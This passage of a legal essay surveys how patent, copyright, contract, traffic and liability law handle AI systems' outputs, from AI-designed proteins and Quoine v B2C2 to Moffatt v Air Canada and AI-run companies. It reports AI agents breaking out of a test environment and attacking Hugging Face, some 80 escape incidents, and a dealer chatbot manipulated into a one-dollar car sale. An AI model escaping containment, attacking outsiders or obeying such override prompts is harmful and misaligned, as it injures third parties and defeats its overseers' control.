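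The office avoids that harsh result by comparing AI systems to laboratory equipment, software and research databases. It accepts that they may "generate ideas" and cites old cases that allowed inventors to use other people's ideas and help. The comparison works well when the model supplies a hint or a missing detail, but badly when it supplies the whole invention. A human helper who did that would be the inventor instead of the person who asked for help, but when the helper is a machine, the invention has no inventor.

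### A scientist asks for a protein

Suppose a scientist asks a model for a small protein that binds IL-17A, one of OpenAI's five targets. The model returns 60 designs, a laboratory makes all of them, and six bind. The scientist wants to patent the best one.

Under US law, the scientist had only a goal when making the request. The complete idea first appeared in the model's answer, so the scientist read it rather than formed it. Testing might make up for this, because nobody knew beforehand which of the 60 would work. American law recognises that in chemistry and biology an inventor sometimes has no definite idea until an experiment succeeds. In 2024, the USPTO left open the possibility that a person could qualify as an inventor by making a significant contribution through a successful experiment on an AI system's output.

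But both versions of the guidance rely on a 1994 case that supports the opposite answer. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr*, a drug company's scientists had the idea of treating HIV with the compound AZT, and government researchers tested it for them. For five of the six patents, the Federal Circuit held that the company's scientists had already conceived the invention and that the government researchers had merely confirmed it. In the protein example, the scientist confirmed an idea that came from the model.

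So probably nobody could truthfully be named as the inventor of this protein in the United States, and it could not be validly patented. The USPTO might still grant a patent, because it generally presumes that the people named on an application are the inventors, and Rich and Borella consider it unlikely to look further. But if the scientist sued a competitor over the patent, the competitor's lawyers could ask for the laboratory's records and prompts. A court could then declare the patent invalid for naming the wrong inventor, or unenforceable if the scientist had deliberately misled the office.

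The German ruling on DABUS requires only that a person had a significant influence on the result. The scientist would probably qualify as the inventor because they chose the target, ran the model and picked the best protein by experiment. Germany could then grant a patent if the protein was new and not obvious.

The answer changes with how much the scientist does. No court in either country seems to have ruled on a protein designed by AI, so these are predictions:

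| What the scientist does | United States | Germany |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names the target and tests the designs | Probably no inventor | Probably the inventor |
| Also specifies where the protein should attach and what shape it should have | Arguable | Almost certainly the inventor |
| Alters a successful design so that it binds more tightly | Inventor of the altered protein | Inventor of the altered protein |
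| Works out a new medical use for the protein | Inventor of the use only | Inventor of the use, and perhaps of the protein |

The same scientist could therefore be correctly named as the inventor in Munich but not in Washington. The difference would not show up in the filing formalities, because an American application can keep the filing date of an earlier foreign one if both name the same human inventor, as they would here. The USPTO refuses the earlier date if the foreign application names an AI as the sole inventor. If the foreign application names a human and an AI together, the applicant can keep the date but must leave the AI off the American form.

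The influence test would produce odd results in the AES project. The researcher's messages greatly influenced the outcome, since Claude had been ready to give up, but people don't usually call encouragement inventing. In a patentable version of the case, a German court would have to decide whether "influence" means causing a result or contributing to its content. An American court would find the case easier, because the researcher plainly conceived nothing.

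Even with an undisputed inventor, the protein patent might be worth little. In *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023), the US Supreme Court struck down patent claims to a class of antibodies defined by what they do, because Amgen had not explained how to make them all. The scientist could probably claim only the successful protein and close variants of it, and a competitor could ask the same model for a different one. A patent office might also reject the protein as obvious if any biologist could get it by asking a model. Obviousness will become a bigger obstacle as models improve, whatever happens to the rules on inventorship.

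### Copyright without a human author

The same issue arose in copyright law in a simpler form. In 2018 Thaler applied to register a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, and listed his AI software as its author. Schneider (2026), in *The Final Word?*, recounts what followed. The US Copyright Office rejected the application in 2022. A district court upheld the rejection in 2023, calling human authorship a "bedrock requirement of copyright", and an appeals court agreed in 2025. The case, *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, ended on 2 March 2026 when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

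The appeals court reasoned much as patent judges had about DABUS. Under the Copyright Act, the author is the first owner of the work, the copyright normally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and some rights pass to a surviving spouse or children. A machine can't own property and has no life, spouse or children. Thaler also argued that he should count as the author because he had built and used the machine, but he raised this too late, so the court did not decide it. The ruling therefore covers works that an applicant attributes entirely to a machine, but does not settle how much a person must add to become the author.

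The human-only rule for copyright affects the 722 mathematics manuscripts. Copyright protects the wording of a proof but not the theorem. If the model wrote a manuscript and nobody reworked it, probably no one owns the US copyright in its text. OpenAI lost little as a result, since it put the papers in a public repository.

Britain took a different approach in section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which covers works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats whoever made the necessary arrangements for the work as its author, and protection lasts for 50 years. The machine receives no legal status, and the owner doesn't have to claim creative input. Parliament acted well before the technology was ready, since few computers in 1988 could have produced a picture or text worth owning without a human author.

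The rule has never worked very well. Several people may have made the arrangements for an AI-generated picture, including the developer, the person who typed the prompt and that person's employer. In a 2006 case about a pool video game, the High Court decided that the game's designer, rather than the player, had made the arrangements for its images, but courts have had few other chances to explain the rule. British law also requires a work to be original, and judges now connect originality with an author's own creative choices. A work with no human author seems unlikely to pass that test.

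The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) may lead to the rule's repeal. The public consultation that preceded it found the rule uncertain and little used, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Report on Copyright and AI Concludes More Evidence Is Needed*. Ireland, New Zealand and Hong Kong have similar provisions, though Mondaq wrongly says no other jurisdiction does.

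The UK government would end protection for wholly computer-generated works and keep it for AI-assisted works with creative human input, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026). SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* explains that the government believes copyright should encourage and protect human creativity, and that it found minimal evidence that the existing rule materially affects creativity or innovation. These reasons have little to do with what machines can do. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) describes removal as likely but notes that the government had deferred the decision while it monitored developments, so the 1988 rule remained in force at the time of the report. Machines have only recently become able to produce the works the rule was written for, and Britain may now repeal it.

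### Who needs the incentive

The HAWK attack looks like a case where the law is behind AI capability. A machine devised something new and useful, and the human in charge supplied none of the ideas, but the machine would not count as an inventor under American law even if the attack were patentable.

But under most of the DABUS rulings, an inventor must be a human being as well as able to devise things, and the USPTO excludes AI systems "regardless of their sophistication". Progress in AI is therefore not enough to show that the exclusion is mistaken.

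Another reason for the exclusion is the purpose of patents. The patent office wrote in its 2024 guidance, as quoted by FedScoop, that patents "function to incentivize and reward human ingenuity". A model doesn't need the prospect of a patent to work on a protein, which is a good reason not to name it as the inventor. This is a weaker reason to refuse a patent altogether, because patents also motivate companies, which are not inventors either, to pay for research and clinical trials.

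On the other hand, cheap discoveries need less encouragement. If a model can produce an invention for the price of a few hours' computing, a 20-year monopoly is a generous reward. Anthropic and OpenAI published their cryptographic and mathematical results without patents, presumably because publicity was worth more to them. Their choice is weak evidence about medicines, where testing costs far more than discovery. The law does lag there in one respect, since American law has no good answer to who should own a valuable invention that no human conceived. Though flawed, the British copyright rule of 1988 shows that a legislature can assign ownership without treating the machine as an inventor or author.

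### Overstating the human part

Critics of human-only rules reply that they tempt applicants to overstate what people did, and Thaler's second defeat in Britain supports their argument. In the protein example, a scientist who admits having only named a target and run some tests may lose the American patent, while one who claims to have worked out the protein's shape in advance will probably keep it, because the patent office doesn't usually check.

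Rich and Borella advise inventors to write down or sketch their specific vision of an invention before using AI, record any changes they make to the AI's designs, and save their prompts and the replies. This is sensible advice, but a dishonest inventor could produce the sketch afterwards. A full log of the exchanges with the model would be harder to fake.

There is little evidence that applicants exaggerate their own contributions. No American court seems to have struck down a patent because a person took credit for an AI system's idea. This is weak reassurance because successful concealment leaves no record and only a small share of patents reach court.

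The best-documented case comes from copyright. In 2022 the artist Kris Kashtanova registered a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, without telling the Copyright Office that the image generator Midjourney had produced the pictures. Officials found out from Kashtanova's social media posts. In 2023 they cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one covering the text and the arrangement of words and images. Nobody showed that Kashtanova had meant to deceive the office. The case shows that an examiner can register machine-made work as human work, and that the mistake may come to light only because the applicant talks about it.

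In public, people have more reason to exaggerate the machine's role. Faisal describes OpenAI's protein experiment as one without a specialised biology model "in the loop", then names three specialised programs that chose the sequences and filtered the candidates. Anthropic, which sells access to its models, says Claude achieved its cryptographic results "mostly autonomously". Anthropic's detailed account supports this, but the company is the only source for what its researchers contributed.

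A company that announces that its AI made a discovery autonomously and then seeks an American patent on it would have to argue that one of its employees conceived the invention. A competitor could cite the announcement to dispute this. That risk discourages AI developers, who want publicity, from exaggerating what their systems did alone. A drug company that uses a model without publicizing it has made no announcement that a competitor could cite.

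## How contract, traffic and liability law treat machine actions without personhood

Patent law may deny a patent to an invention that no person conceived. Contract law could have had the same problem, because a contract needs two parties who intend to make it, and a program that places orders has no intentions. American law reformers avoided this in 1999 by attributing a program's deals to whoever uses the program. Traffic and liability law have since found similar ways to give machine actions legal effect while still treating machines as things.

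### Contracts that no human reads

The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute for American states. Every state except New York has adopted it, according to the law firm note Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without a human reviewing what it does. Section 14 then sets out three rules:

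1. Two electronic agents can form a contract with each other, even if no individual knew what they were doing or what terms they reached.
2. An electronic agent and a human can form a contract, for example when the human clicks a button knowing that the program will then complete the deal.
3. Ordinary contract law determines the terms.

The drafters had everyday cases in mind. A customer orders a novel from an online bookshop, and the shop's computer confirms the order before any employee sees it. A carmaker's computer orders parts when preset conditions arise, and the supplier's computer accepts the order and arranges shipment. In their official comment, the drafters explain that the necessary intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". A carmaker that sets up an ordering program therefore intends, in advance and in general, every order the program places within its settings.

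These rules require little ability from a program. It has to receive a message, check it against some conditions and send a reply, which computers could do well before 1999. Back in 1971, in an English case about a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner of an automatic ticket machine makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money. For programs of this kind, the Act was on time or a few years late, because businesses were already relying on such deals.

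The drafters also considered programs more capable than those of their day. They described an electronic agent as a tool with "no independent volition of its own", but thought it conceivable that AI would produce agents able to "act autonomously, and not just automatically" within the Act's useful life. They quoted a 1996 article by the lawyers Tom Allen and Robin Widdison about computers that learn from experience and devise new instructions. If that happened, the drafters wrote, courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent to take account of it.

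This was about 25 years early, but it was only an invitation, because the comment doesn't specify what a court should change. Section 14 already covers a language model that books a hotel, since it applies regardless of how the program works. Mistakes are harder to deal with. Under certain conditions, another section of the Act lets a human who makes an error while dealing with someone else's electronic agent escape the result, but it doesn't do the same for a person whose own agent makes a bad deal. That person has to rely on the general law of mistake.

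### Ten bitcoin for one ether

The general law of mistake often depends on what each side knew, and two programs trading at night know nothing in the legal sense. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) is the leading judgment on this problem. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and placed most of the standing orders on it through a program of its own. B2C2 was a trading firm whose software also placed orders there automatically. The trouble developed in three steps:

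1. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its program, which could then no longer fetch prices from other exchanges. The exchange ran short of orders.
2. B2C2's software needed market prices to work from. When it found too few, it fell back on a price that its designer, Maxime Boonen, had written in beforehand. The price was ten bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate of 0.04.
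3. Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. It automatically bought ether for them at the best price on offer, which on 19 April was B2C2's.

B2C2 sold about 309 ether, worth roughly 12 bitcoin, for 3,092 bitcoin. Quoine noticed the next day and reversed the 13 trades. B2C2 sued for breach of contract.

Under Singapore law a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other knew it. Four of the five judges held that, when deterministic programs make the contract, a court should examine the programmer's state of mind. They asked whether Boonen had written the fallback price knowing that only somebody making a mistake would accept it, and whether he had meant to profit from the mistake.

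The trial judge had found that Boonen had not. Boonen wanted the software always to have some number to work with, and he wanted to protect B2C2 against unexpected events. The majority accepted this. They also thought the two customers were mistaken about how reliably the exchange would work, which is not a term of the trade, and B2C2 won its contract claim.

The majority took into account everything the programmer learned up to the time the contract was made. Otherwise, someone could notice a fault, leave the software running to exploit it, and claim innocence because the code was written before they found it.

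Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of the trades. The answer was easy here, because when B2C2 saw the results the next morning, it wrote to Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote, and he saw no reason why using them should bind people to trades caused by an obvious malfunction. The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade by algorithm without reserving a right to check the results, so it was artificial to imagine a human reviewing each deal.

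### When nobody chose the price

The programmer test worked in *Quoine* because Boonen, the programmer, had picked the number ten and could explain to a court why. When a language model negotiates, nobody chooses its offers in this way. Its developer trained it on vast amounts of text without any particular sale in mind, and its user may have typed only a sentence or two.

The judges limited their test to deterministic programs, which they described both as always giving the same output for the same input and as doing only what someone programmed them to do, without developing their own responses. B2C2's software fitted both descriptions. A language model can fit the first without the second, because its operator can switch off the randomness in how it chooses words and get nearly the same answer every time, although no human wrote that answer. The programmer test depends on the second description,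 so it can fail for a modern AI agent even if the agent is perfectly repeatable.

In an earlier Singapore case, which the judges in *Quoine* discussed at length, a website listed laser printers at S$66 instead of S$3,854, and six people ordered 1,606 of them. The court held the contracts void because the buyers knew the price was an error.

Suppose one buyer had instead told an AI agent to look for bargains and gone to bed. The agent finds the printers, records in its working notes that the price is probably a mistake that the seller will soon correct, and orders several hundred. If a human employee had written that note, the seller could escape the contract, because the law generally treats what employees learn in their work as their employer's knowledge. But under the programmer test, nobody knew about the mistake, because the developer had never heard of the printers and the buyer was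 asleep.

The case remains easy if the buyer told the agent to hunt for pricing errors, or read the note and let the order stand, because the buyer then has the guilty knowledge personally. Mance's approach gives the better answer for the sleeping buyer, because any reasonable person would have recognised the error and a firm shouldn't gain a legal advantage by handing its shopping to software that spots mistakes. His approach makes contracts less certain, since people can reopen a deal, but he would have refused to undo trades at the expense of innocent third parties.

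The programmer test is unusual because it assumes that the machine cannot work out its own responses. That was true of B2C2's software in 2017, and the court's ruling fitted it well, but the agents of 2026 can work out their own responses, and the law is behind them. The trial judge anticipated this, writing that the law on knowledge would develop as disputes arose, particularly where a computer "could therefore be said to have a mind of its own".

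### The United Nations model law

The Model Law on Automated Contracting (UNCITRAL, 2025) includes rules for programs whose outputs nobody can predict. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted it in July 2024, and the General Assembly recommended it to all countries that December. It has legal force only where a country enacts it.

Under the model law, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract merely because no human reviewed it, whether or not the system is deterministic. The parties can agree on how to attribute the system's actions. Otherwise, the actions are attributed to the person who uses the system to carry them out, even if the outcome was unexpected. The accompanying guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. This is useful when an AI agent runs on another company's servers, because these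 factors point to the customer who sent the agent shopping, not the company that hosts it.

The guide describes automated systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. The drafters avoided the words "autonomous" and "decision" because either might suggest a will. Chesterman takes a similar view of existing law, comparing an algorithm's error to a slip of the pen that binds the writer. The comparison suits the carmaker's ordering program. It describes a negotiating agent poorly, because a pen doesn't choose the words, but it does put the risk on the person who decided to use the machine.

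The drafters also considered a rule on state of mind, under which courts would have looked at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into use. They dropped the idea because national laws differ so much, and left the problem to judges.

An optional article stops a party from relying on a system's action if the system's user could not reasonably have expected the action and that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. For example, if a café's agent ordered 4,000 kilograms of coffee instead of 40, a supplier who knew the café's usual orders could not insist on payment.

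The article gives no clear result when applied to *Quoine*, because it does not specify when the other party should have known. B2C2 did not understand the error until the morning after its software made the trades. When agents act on both sides, a court still has to decide what a party should have known if it did not see the transaction happen.

UNCITRAL noted that businesses mostly used automated contracting for routine, low-risk deals, and expected AI to take on more complicated bargaining later. The model law therefore addressed validity before businesses widely used AI for such bargaining. How quickly countries will enact it is uncertain. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes a newer text meant to help Commonwealth countries adopt this model law and UNCITRAL's other recent ones. UNCITRAL's first model law on electronic commerce, from 1996, took years to spread, but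 more than 100 jurisdictions have now adopted it.

### The system as driver

Driving is far harder for a machine than placing an order. American officials recognised machine drivers before any company regularly ran cars on public roads without a human ready to take over. Google had made only one such trip, in October 2015, when a prototype carried Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, alone through Austin, Texas.

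In November 2015 Google asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, how a car without a steering wheel or pedals could meet federal standards. Those standards refer to "the driver", whom the regulations define as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control. NHTSA's chief counsel, Paul Hemmersbaugh, replied in February 2016 that the agency would treat Google's self-driving system as the driver. He reasoned that if no occupant could drive the car, it made more sense to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the driving".

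NHTSA's letter to Google only interpreted equipment standards. It gave the driving system no licence, duties or liability, although many headlines announced that a computer could now legally be a driver. Where a standard required a warning to be visible to the driver, for instance, Google might comply by sending the information to the system. Another standard required a foot-operated brake. Since the system has no feet, NHTSA said that Google would need an exemption or a new rule.

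NHTSA also took Google's description of the design as given, much as the British courts took Stephen Thaler's account of DABUS as given. The cars then on the road were less capable than the design Google described. Ten days after the letter, one of Google's test cars moved into the path of a bus in Mountain View, California, at about two miles an hour. Nobody was hurt. The car moved because its software had predicted that the bus would give way, as the human test driver had also expected.

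State legislatures went beyond equipment and specified who counts as the driver or operator. Michigan's law of December 2016 makes an engaged driving system the driver or operator for traffic rules, and treats it as performing electronically every physical act the law requires of a driver. Florida adopted a similar rule in 2019 that applies whether or not anyone is in the car. Texas chose more practical wording in 2017, which made the system's owner the operator for traffic purposes and treated the system itself only as licensed.

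The Texas wording makes clear who receives the ticket, which remains unclear if the law only calls the system the operator. California had no good solution to this problem for years. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo car that had made an illegal U-turn and found nobody to fine. Since July 2026, California officers have been able to send a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer.

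Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 doesn't call the system a driver at all. It divides the driver's responsibilities among people and companies:

- A company, the "authorised self-driving entity", answers for how the vehicle drives itself. The government can fine it or withdraw the authorisation.
- A person in the driving seat, the "user-in-charge", generally can't be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, but keeps other duties, such as insuring it.
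- If the car runs with nobody in charge on board, a licensed operator has to oversee the journey.
- An insurer pays the victims of a crash first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. This comes from an earlier Act of 2018.

Chesterman mentions an "automated driving system entity" among proposals to give AI systems some form of legal personality. The British entity has a similar name but is an ordinary company that vouches for the system.

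The British Act also specifies the ability a vehicle must have and requires evidence of it. The vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally without a human controlling it or watching the road ready to intervene. The safety principles behind that test have to aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. That standard is higher than the average, which includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Because the government authorises vehicles only after they pass, this kind of recognition can hardly run ahead of capability, but it can easily run behind. People in Phoenix had been able to hail a car with no driver since 2020, while the British government planned to have pilot services from the spring of 2026 and the whole Act in force in the second half of 2027.

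### The driving record, 2016 and 2026

In 2016 Waymo, then still Google's project, reported about one human takeover every 5,100 miles in California. In February 2026 it reported more than 400,000 rides a week across six American metropolitan areas with nobody in the driver's seat, and by then its cars had covered at least 127 million miles that way. Waymo counted about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers had in the same cities, and about 80% fewer causing any injury.

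The two sets of figures can't yield a single rate of improvement because one counts takeovers and the other counts crashes. Waymo itself made the comparison with humans, which depends on estimates of how many minor crashes human drivers never report. Its cars work in cities Waymo has mapped in detail, and remote staff provide guidance when the software can't confidently choose what to do.

Waymo's mileage is still too small to say much about deaths. The United States has roughly 1.2 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven, so human drivers would average about one or two fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has covered. With numbers this small, a few chance crashes could completely change the comparison.

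Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly passed stopped school buses. NHTSA opened an investigation in January 2026 after a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. Its rival Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had already hit.

Even with these reservations, the change since 2016 is very large. NHTSA's letter and Michigan's law were written for machines that could drive with no human ready to take over. Google had shown this on one trip in Austin, but regular driverless operation began only in late 2017, so the letter and the law came a year or two early. A decade later, such machines carry paying passengers every day, and California's law on traffic tickets and Britain's law on authorisation have had to catch up.

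### An airline and its chatbot

Most harm that AI systems do to customers is more ordinary than a car crash. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. According to another page of the site, the airline did not give the discount after travel. Moffatt took the flight and applied for the discount, but Air Canada refused it.

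In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before a small claims tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told Moffatt, a customer. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. He held that the chatbot was part of the website. He found that the airline had failed to take reasonable care that its information was accurate, and that a customer had no reason to trust one page over another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

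A tribunal at this level sets no binding precedent, but the reasoning is hard to fault. It requires only that the chatbot can produce a sentence that a customer might believe. Rivers didn't need to find out whether the chatbot was a language model or a set of stored replies. The law of negligent misrepresentation, which predates chatbots, covered the case without any change.

The same law protects companies from customers who trick a chatbot. In December 2023 a man told a California car dealer's chatbot to agree with everything and call each offer legally binding, then got it to agree to sell him a Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The dealer didn't honour the deal, and a court would have been very unlikely to enforce it, because the man could not reasonably have believed the offer was genuine.

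### Chatbots as products

Moffatt had to show that the airline had been careless. New Jersey's Assembly Bill A5607 would remove that requirement for people injured by a chatbot. It would classify chatbots as consumer products and give providers a duty to ensure that using them does not injure the user (Giella, 2026, *New Jersey bill aims to hold AI chatbots to a higher standard*). A provider could be liable even if it had taken all reasonable care. The duty would extend to businesses that make someone else's chatbot available, and it would cover general-purpose assistants as well as the companion chatbots that California and New York already regulate.

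A5607 follows a model bill drafted by three advocacy groups, which treats chatbots as products, not people. A competing New Jersey bill from May 2026 would impose larger penalties, $20,000 per violation instead of $5,000, but would excuse companies that had made reasonable efforts. The difference matters most when careful testing misses a harm. If a developer tests a model on a million conversations and it gives dangerous advice in the next one, the developer might avoid a penalty under the May bill but would probably have to pay under A5607.

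There is a good case for making the provider pay. It chose to sell a system whose replies it can't fully predict, and it can spread the cost over millions of users. The injured person didn't make that choice and can't spread the cost. But a duty to prevent all injury goes further than ordinary product liability, which requires a defect. Read literally, it could make a provider pay when a chatbot gave sound advice and the user came to harm anyway. Small businesses might stop offering chatbots rather than insure against that. Ross Barnes, an AI consultant who told Giella that the product approach is the right instinct, also warned against rules that lock in today's technology.

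Like the EU's new product liability rules, the bill assumes only that software can hurt people. It plainly can, so by that standard the bill is late. Chatbots reached a mass public at the end of 2022, and A5607 was still in committee in mid-November 2026. American courts had begun to act without it. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against the maker of a companion chatbot over a teenager's death, but the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so there was no final ruling on the question.

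### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over harm its AI agents had done to outsiders. In July, agents that the company was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI has said that it has improved safety since the summer (Wells, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, 2026).

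Bonta's case concerns what OpenAI did before the attack, so it does not depend on anyone at the company having told the agents to attack, and no one is said to have done so. He alleges that the attack was foreseeable from the way OpenAI ran its tests and was one of 80 known incidents. At a press conference he rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines".

Foreseeability is a more promising way to handle machine choices that nobody programmed than the test in *Quoine*, where the court asked whether the programmer, Boonen, had known that anyone who accepted his price must be making a mistake. A plaintiff can usually show that a harm was foreseeable by proving only that a careful company would have expected harm of that general kind. If agents have escaped their limits many times, a company can expect another escape even if it can't predict the target or method. A developer's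 own tests may even count against it, because a record of its agents' capabilities makes it harder to claim that the danger was a surprise.

California's choice of legal claim is less secure. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of making deceptive claims about safety. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something that belongs to the community, such as a clean river. California's courts have stretched the idea to cover companies that promoted lead paint, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to extend it to a maker of opioid drugs. OpenAI can argue that an attack on one company's computers harmed that company and not the public. The state answers that everyone else has to pay for protection against the next attack.

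The suit presupposes agents that can do serious damage without instructions, and by July 2026 they existed. California acted within four months using doctrines much older than computers, so the law was hardly late, although it was applied only after the damage. The law would have more trouble with a developer that had tested cautiously, contained its agents well and still lost control of them. New Jersey's bill would not help the victim of such an accident, because it protects chatbot users, not outsiders attacked by someone else's agents.

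## Companies run by AI agents

OpenAI had human managers when California sued it over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but some lawyers and politicians now want to let an AI system manage a company. This would not require a new kind of legal personhood, because a company is already a legal person. The AI system would decide what the company does, and the owners could normally lose no more than they had invested. In 2026, Argentina's government and officials in Delaware each drafted a law for such companies. Twelve years earlier, an American law professor had argued that existing law already allowed them.

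### A company with no members

Shawn Bayern of Florida State University made that argument in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014). A limited liability company, or LLC, is an American form of company whose owners, known as members, can arrange its affairs more or less as they like in a contract called the operating agreement. Bayern's method works like this:

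1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement that commits the company to acting as a particular program decides.
3. The person resigns, which leaves the company with no members.

The program still isn't a legal person, but it now controls one, and nobody inside the company can overrule it.

Under the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model statute that many states have adopted, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But an operating agreement can replace most of the Act's rules, and the 90-day rule isn't on the Act's list of exceptions. Bayern concluded that the founder could cancel the rule in the agreement before leaving the LLC without a member. If a court insisted on a member, the founder could form two LLCs, make each the only member of the other, and then leave both.

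In *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018), the American lawyer Matthew Scherer rejected Bayern's reading, and the statute gives him some support. It defines an operating agreement as an agreement of the members, so once the last member leaves, there may be no agreement left to cancel the 90-day rule. It also seems unlikely that the drafters meant to permit ownerless companies by leaving one item off a list. The rules vary by state. In Delaware, an LLC that loses its last member dissolves unless a successor or a new member joins in time.

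No court is known to have decided the point. Brooklyn Law School's *BLIP Clinic Explores Law in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a student clinic that considered forming an AI-run LLC, whose first business goal would be to invent things, much as Stephen Thaler said his AI system DABUS did. The clinic acknowledged that it was uncertain whether the plan would work, because of differences between jurisdictions. Opening a bank account could also be difficult, since American banks generally have to identify a human who controls the company first.

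Most people who want an AI-run company can avoid the dispute by keeping a human as the member, who promises to follow the software. The human directors of Deep Knowledge Ventures made a similar promise about the algorithm VITAL. Bayern's reading matters in the rarer case where no human can override the software.

In 2014 a program could not have done much with such a company. Software could hold bitcoin and pay for server space, but it could not negotiate a lease or instruct a lawyer. If Bayern was right, American company law was far ahead of AI capability by accident, because legislators had written flexible rules for small businesses without thinking about software.

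### LoPucki's warning

Lynn LoPucki, a professor of business law, agreed with Bayern and was alarmed that he was right. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki predicted that companies controlled by algorithms would do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over human-controlled companies, because a program wouldn't be held back by the fear of prison that may restrain a human manager. A company would also give the program an identity to trade under, so the people dealing with it need never learn that no human was in charge.

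LoPucki doubted that governments could stop AI agents from running companies. American states often don't know who controls the companies they register. They also compete for registrations, and a company that dislikes one state's rules can move to another. A state that adopted strict rules alone would therefore lose business without making anybody safer.

The part about crime is the weaker half of the argument. Criminals already use shell companies with hired human directors, and an AI agent can break into computers without a company, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A registered company even gives the authorities assets to freeze. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026) builds on this point by proposing that AI agents hold their resources through a special company, an "A-corp". An agent needs resources, above all computing power, to pursue any goal,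 and courts could find and confiscate those held by an A-corp. Humans would own each A-corp, and the public record would have to show every change of ownership.

That answers LoPucki only if agents have to use such companies. An agent that can rent servers anonymously would have no reason to put its assets where a court can reach them, unless being an A-corp gave it advantages it could not get otherwise. LoPucki's prediction about competition between states has held up much better.

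### Argentina's automated companies

In the *Financial Times* in 2026, Argentina's president, Javier Milei, proposed companies run by AI agents. *A Company That Was Nobody*, an essay in favour of the idea, recounts the exchange that followed. The historian Yuval Noah Harari called the proposal an all-purpose key that would open our financial, economic and political systems to machines. Milei replied with an argument from Harari's own book, that humans have always used fictions to organise collective work.

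Milei is right that a company is a fiction, and limited liability is perhaps the most useful part of it. People will invest in a risky venture if they can lose their stake but not their house. But this argument is about investors and holds whoever manages the company, whereas Harari was worried about who gets to use the fiction.

Milei's government sent its bill to Congress at the end of May. According to El Cronista, current law requires a company's members to be people, or legal persons represented by people, and most types of company need at least two members. The bill, Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Ley General de Sociedades* (2026), would replace all of company law. Its one short article on automation, Article 14, covers any company that does business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. Such a company would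 have to declare this in its statutes and include "Automatizada" in its name.

The draft is more modest than the talk of companies without humans suggested. Article 1 still requires one or more persons to contribute to the company. These members can themselves be companies, and Article 24 lets one single-member company own another. A human may therefore be several companies away from the business, but the draft contains nothing like Bayern's company with no members. The definition in Article 14 also depends on staff rather than management, so a firm with a human director and no employees could qualify, while a firm run by an AI system might not if it employed one human. A separate chapter of the bill, on organisations that run on blockchain software, requires human administrators.

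An automated company would be liable, with its own assets, for harm its AI agents cause. Article 14 does not require it to hold minimum capital or insurance. Article 18 limits the members' losses to what they agreed to contribute, even for unpaid wages and taxes. If the company has no assets left, a victim could ask a court to disregard its separate legal personality under Article 3, which applies when someone has used a company to break the law, act in bad faith or frustrate other people's rights. The victim would not have to prove that anyone intended to defraud. But judges would have to apply the exception narrowly and case by case, and it might well not cover an honest owner whose AI agent made a ruinous mistake.

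In *El oficialismo saca del congelador el proyecto de ley de sociedades*, Ybarra (2026) reported on 11 August that the governing party had revived Senate committee debate on the stalled bill despite criticism. Nine days later, according to El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026), the government conceded a point on automated companies. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party's senators, announced that these companies would be required to have a responsible human or legal person. The bill was then still in committee, with more hearings to come.

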